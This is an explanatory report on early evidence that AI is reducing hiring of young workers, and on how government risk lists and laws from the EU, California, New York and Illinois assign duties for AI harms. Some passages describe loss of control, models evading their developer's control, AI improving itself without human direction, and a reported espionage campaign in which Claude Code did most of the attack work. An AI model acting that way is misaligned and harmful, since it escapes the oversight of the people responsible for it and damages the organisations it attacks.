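Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Several other changes could have produced a similar pattern.

A general slowdown in hiring affects young people first because so many of them are looking for a first job. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 and 1,000 in their forties. Each year, 300 of the younger workers change jobs or age out of the group, and 300 new ones replace them. Among the older workers, 100 leave and 100 arrive. If firms cut hiring by a fifth in both groups, the younger group shrinks by 60 and the older group by 20. The effect may be larger in occupations exposed to AI because they often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not need a degree.

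According to Fortune (2026), critics, including economists at Google, objected to the first version of the ADP study as soon as it appeared in August 2025. Interest rates had risen sharply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms that pay more to borrow tend to hire less. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, mostly have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

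Remote work is harder to rule out. Someone new to a job learns less from colleagues who are at home, so a firm may prefer to hire people who already know the work. Remote jobs also tend to be exposed to AI, since a model can often do work that is done entirely on a computer. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports this link for France. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They think it premature to blame AI, because its link with junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because of the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on job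 advertisements and professional profiles on social media.

The table shows how much the gap between workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks when the ADP study accounts for each explanation. The 95% intervals are approximate and based on the study's standard errors.

| Explanation taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
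|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −20 to 1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to 3 |

Adjusting for education makes by far the most difference. If something else has hurt young graduates since 2022, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the lower, adjusted figures are closer to the effect of AI. But AI might hurt graduates precisely because it can do what they learned at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

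The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when people could do much of this work from home. By mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed. They have since lost about 30 points. Of those, 13 reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after November 2022 and cannot be explained as a return to the pre-pandemic level.

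A more serious doubt is whether the results apply to the wider economy, since ADP's customers tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a national Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), concedes that this raises legitimate questions about how widely the results apply. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to technical choices. Other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

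### France and Canada

The French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar fall in hiring. Their October 2026 Banque de France post, *Generative AI*, uses administrative records of people starting and ending permanent contracts. From November 2022 to March 2026, new permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs, which include translation and journalism. The researchers had a language model score each occupation's exposure, taking into account whether the work needs expertise, physical presence or contact with people.

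Endings of permanent contracts fell as well, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. If an exposed occupation used to take on 100 young people a year and lose 90, it would now take on 72 and lose about 69, so it would grow by about 3 people a year instead of 10. Someone who looked only at hiring would greatly overestimate the loss of jobs. The two declines may reinforce each other, because people who see few openings stay where they are, and their employers then have fewer vacancies to fill. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

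In a survey of about 7,000 French companies in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that the companies expected AI's effect on employment to grow and to be moderately negative over the next three years.

In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI, though more slowly among younger and less educated workers. In November 2026 the agency reported little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI.

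Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that Canada's youth job market had worsened most for teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places such as shops and restaurants, so language models are unlikely to be the cause. Royer and Tapp attribute part of the decline to a slowing economy. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but reports that young people are losing ground to older workers in fields related to AI.

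The Canadian and American results are compatible, because a weak economy can reduce all youth hiring while AI reduces it further in some occupations. But the Canadian results show why a fall in youth hiring since 2022 is not in itself evidence that AI is the cause. If AI has an effect, there should be a difference between jobs that are exposed to it and jobs that are not. Researchers have found a clear difference in France and in the ADP data, but not in every country or survey.

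### A safety problem or a political one

Some researchers treat job losses as an AI safety issue because large enough losses could weaken people's influence over governments and companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nurses, for example, can close a hospital by striking. If machines did nearly all the work, strikes would no longer be a threat, and a state funded by taxes from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose control over their future in this way, perhaps permanently, even if every model followed its instructions.

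The argument against treating job losses as a safety problem is partly that developers cannot prevent them by training models to refuse harmful requests. A company can train a model to refuse to give a bomb recipe, but an ordinary translation is not harmful in itself, and refusing to translate would defeat the purpose of the product. Customers also gain from cheaper translation, and governments decide how to divide such gains and the losses through taxes, benefits and job training. A company that withheld a model to protect translators' jobs would be setting economic policy for people who had not elected it.

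This second argument is persuasive for job losses of the size seen so far. A government can help young graduates who take longer to find a first job without a developer's safety team. But the argument assumes that elected governments will keep responding to the people who lose out, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Pensioners are some evidence against that doubt, because they do little paid work and governments still court their votes. However, pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, so they are only a rough guide to a country where hardly anyone works.

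### Frameworks and layoff notices

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contain no capability threshold for job losses. If five million people each lost $60,000 a year, their combined loss of $300 billion a year might be severe enough for OpenAI's framework, though part of that money would go to employers and customers. But the framework also requires harm to be sudden or impossible to undo, and job losses would probably be neither, because unemployment usually builds slowly enough for governments to respond.

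OpenAI's framework covers the automation of one profession. A model reaches the "high" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI set that threshold because such a model might speed up the development of more dangerous ones, not because engineers might lose their jobs.

Developers measure how well models can do paid work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test built from professional tasks in 44 occupations, and the best model then available matched or beat human professionals nearly half the time. Anthropic publishes the records of Claude's use that Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on. Job displacement was at first only named as a risk, and developers now test for it more or less routinely, but none is known to have delayed a release because of the results.

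Legislators have mostly asked employers for information. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its notice form for employers to tick if automation contributed to the layoffs. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked it. The companies may have had other reasons for the layoffs, or they may have preferred not to disclose that automation played a part. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and government agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI.

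The payroll studies found that firms have mainly stopped hiring young people rather than laying them off, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the effect. The Hawley-Warner bill would partly address this by also requiring employers to report positions they left unfilled because of AI. But employers would have to judge for themselves whether they would have filled a position without AI, and those that blame AI for cuts made for other reasons could do the same in these reports.

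## Official lists and laws: which risks carry duties

Governments name many more AI risks than they require developers to act on. Since November 2023, governments and standards bodies have published lists of risks ranging from hateful text to lost jobs. The laws written for the largest developers cover only a few of these risks, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

### Five broad lists

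In November 2023, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on a joint statement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called bias, privacy and transparency critically important and welcomed other bodies' existing work on them. Their own agenda dealt with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control of these models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation. They mentioned employment only as an area where people already used AI.

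In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It defines twelve risks and leaves out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems, including loss of control. NIST said it focused on risks that already had evidence, but it applied this rule loosely to weapons. It noted that recent research, including the trials by OpenAI and RAND, had found that models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. It kept CBRN weapons on the list because future models might help more, and the same reasoning could have justified including loss of control.

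MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, wanted a standard test that anyone could run on a chatbot. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out 13 categories of hazard and published 43,090 test prompts for seven of them. They chose categories that involved internationally recognized crimes or especially high risks to society or individuals. They wrote the prompts with three imaginary adults in mind: a typical user, a malicious user who knows little about causing harm, and a user at risk of suicide or self-harm. Each test judges a single reply, so it cannot measure unemployment.

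The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition focused on emerging risks. It dropped the first edition's section on bias and added one on human autonomy, which discusses AI companions.

| Harm | Bletchley, 2023 | NIST, 2024 | MLCommons, 2024 | International report, 2025 | International report, 2026 |
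|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or bias | bias | both | hate | bias | no section |
| CBRN weapons | biotechnology | yes | yes | biological and chemical | biological and chemical |
| Cyberattack | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Persuasion | disinformation | disinformation | elections | manipulation of opinion | influence and manipulation |
| Fraud | no | phishing only | under non-violent crimes | yes | yes |
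| Mental health | no | self-harm, emotional entanglement | suicide and self-harm | no section | AI companions |
| Jobs | no | in passing | no | yes | yes |

Only weapons and political deception appear in some form on all five lists. Harm to users' mental health and job losses are covered least consistently, though researchers had named both by 2021.

### How often earlier lists named each risk

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compiled a larger sample than these five lists in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched for documents that classify the risks of AI across many fields, found 74, and sorted the 1,725 entries they extracted into 24 categories. The table shows the categories closest to the harms above.

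| Category | Share of documents that include it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% |
| Inequality and worse employment | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% |

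Discrimination is the most widely named of the 24 categories, and job losses appear more often than fraud. The researchers did not estimate how likely or severe any risk is, so the percentages measure only how often people have written a risk down.

The figures also depend on how the researchers defined the categories. Hacking shares a category with biological weapons, so the 60% doesn't measure how often either appears alone. Mental health has no category of its own. Emotional dependence on a chatbot counts as overreliance, while a reply that encourages self-harm could count as toxic content. One reason may be that Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, which had classified a chatbot posing as a therapist as a problem of misplaced trust. They changed that taxonomy mainly to cover loss of control, attacks on AI systems, and competition between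 developers.

A document can cover a risk without being recorded as covering it, because the researchers filed each entry under the one category that fitted best. For example, they did not record MLCommons as covering fraud, although its benchmark lists scams and fraud under non-violent crimes. They also left out documents about a single type of harm, such as specialist work on fraud or suicide. The 74 documents are not all independent, since three come from Weidinger and overlapping groups of co-authors.

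The median document covers 8 of the 24 risk categories, and none covers them all. Slattery and colleagues found 10 in NIST's guide, 11 in the 2025 International AI Safety Report and 15 in a 2024 framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. The Chinese framework includes fraud, employment and loss of control, so Western governments are not alone in taking a broad view of AI risk.

The researchers also sorted the entries by cause. The largest group, at 18% of entries, was deliberate acts by people after a system's release. Unintended acts by AI systems after release made up 14%. These groups match what have been called misuse and accidents since 2019, so misuse takes up only slightly more of the lists than accidents do.

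### Four risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it regards as carrying "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories have to assess four risks in every such model:

- help with CBRN attacks, by making them much easier or much more damaging
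- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Under the European code, a developer has to decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model, and withhold it or add safeguards if the risk is too high. These duties apply to manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the code appeared.

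The code's definition of manipulation covers only cases that affect a large population or a powerful official, so it excludes a chatbot that persuades one lonely teenager to stop talking to his parents. The code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, and it gives public mental health, discrimination and economic security as examples. Developers must always assess the four specified risks, but they judge for themselves whether their models pose the others.

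### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers do not need the state's permission to release a model.

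The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by deception.

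The definition therefore covers fraud in principle but almost never in practice. Losses from all the complaints the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025 totalled $893 million, which would have been too small to qualify even if one model had committed every one of those frauds in a single incident. Because of the rule on human oversight, an attack on a hospital does not fit the definition's wording on cyberattacks if a criminal directs the model step by step, however many patients die. The EU code, by contrast, covers models that help people carry out attacks.

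SB 53 also includes a test of marginal risk. It exempts information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. This avoids the moving baseline in Reflection AI's assessment of Beam.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

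Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company kept the promises in its safety framework, which outsiders otherwise mostly have to take on trust.

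### Who answers for the other harms

Other laws cover most harms outside these definitions, but they usually put the duty on someone other than the model's developer.

Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applications is responsible for the ranking, even if the bias came from the developer's training data. The employer knows which job it is filling and whom it rejected, so it can detect patterns that the developer would not see. But it cannot retrain the model, and many employers may each have to discover the same fault.

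The duty also falls on different parties for other harms. EU law requires social networks to act on illegal hate speech, while in the United States the First Amendment protects most hateful speech from government punishment. Criminal law punishes the fraudster, and rules on automated calls bind whoever places them. Companion chatbot laws bind the operator of the service, who may also be the developer. Notice laws require employers to report layoffs.

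This division makes sense where the harm depends on how somebody uses a model. But a developer that must test whether its model can help someone make nerve agents before release may have no comparable duty to test for discrimination or emotional dependence. Those harms then come to light through complaints and lawsuits, after people have suffered them.

### Bias leaves the institutes' remits

Some official lists became shorter. Early drafts of the EU code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but by the third draft, in March 2025, it had become an optional example. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. That is a reason to regulate discrimination more widely, but it also means that discrimination fits poorly in rules aimed at a handful of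 developers.

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's official focus therefore included fraud, which the Bletchley signatories had not mentioned, and no longer included bias.

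Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that security had been its focus from the start. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration had already left bias largely to other bodies, which supports his account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act against an organization that discriminates, but unlike Hogarth's institute, they do not routinely test new models before release.

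The institute's work remained somewhat broader than the announcement described. Its researchers led the study of political persuasion among 76,977 people, a subject that clearly bears on free speech.

The American changes went further. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST had written its guide. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework for AI risk.

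The concern about censorship is somewhat reasonable for misinformation, because an official who decides which claims a model may repeat could suppress a lawful opinion. The concern is much weaker when a model ranks equally qualified applicants differently by race, since correcting that doesn't restrict anyone's speech. A researcher who worked with the American institute told Wired in March 2025 that ordinary people should expect unfair and discriminatory AI because of the new priorities.

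American policy continued to address bias, but the meaning of the word changed. In 2024, NIST had used "harmful bias" mainly to mean that a system treated groups unequally or worked worse for some of them. The Trump administration used "bias" to mean a political slant in the answers, and another order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

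### Cyberattack becomes a reason to change a release

Hacking moved up the official lists as bias moved down. Brundage and colleagues had given it one of their three domains in 2018, but for years language models were not very good at it. OpenAI's outside experts tried GPT-4 on cybersecurity tasks in 2022 and found it more useful for drafting phishing messages than for breaking into systems. MLCommons still had no category for cyberattacks in 2024.

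In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It is hard to say whether SB 53 covers an attack like this, because a lawyer could argue either way about whether a few human decisions amount to meaningful oversight.

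Hacking is easier for a developer to act on than most other harms, for two reasons. First, a test can have a clear result, because the model either gets into a practice computer or does not, and no one has to judge whether its answer would have worked. Second, a model can carry out the attack itself, whereas in biology someone still has to do the laboratory work. A high score on a realistic hacking test is therefore closer to the actual harm than a good written plan for a biological attack.

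Defenders need the same skill as attackers. A programmer who asks a model to find the flaw in a company's login page may want to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI's idea of trusted access could help distinguish these users, but it does not work for open-weight models.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

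Moonshot removed some of its model's ability to make it safer, a greater sacrifice than teaching the model to refuse. Users can often get round a refusal, but they can't simply prompt a model to use a technique it never learned. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Much of the remaining ability probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can also train a copy on the missing material.

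### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In its 2024 guide, NIST had left out such dangers because it considered them speculative. The AI Security Institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

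Burnham also spoke about the previous week's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was not finished. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced an urgent inquiry into the attack and a review of every department's defences.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Burnham proposed four guardrails:

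- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposals on incidents and independent checks resemble duties already in California and Illinois law. None of the four mentions bias, fraud, mental health or unemployment, though a government could interpret the promise that AI will be a force for good as covering some of these. Burnham spoke of jobs as something AI could create.

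The G20 had dealt with jobs almost three months earlier, under the American presidency. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), dated 2 September, acknowledges that AI will affect the workforce. The accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) encourage members to share information about changing occupations and to help workers learn new skills, but all of this is voluntary.

The September meeting may make Burnham's task harder. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), all G20 members supported an American approach to AI that favours existing regulators over new ones, although they differed over safety and oversight. That does not rule out the Manchester Compact, since an existing regulator could collect incident reports or appoint independent experts. But a government wary of new regulators may also be wary of giving existing ones more power over its own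 AI companies.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to back a proposed international agreement on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which asked them only to cooperate and study the risks. The new agreement would open their leading developers to outside checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek that agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.
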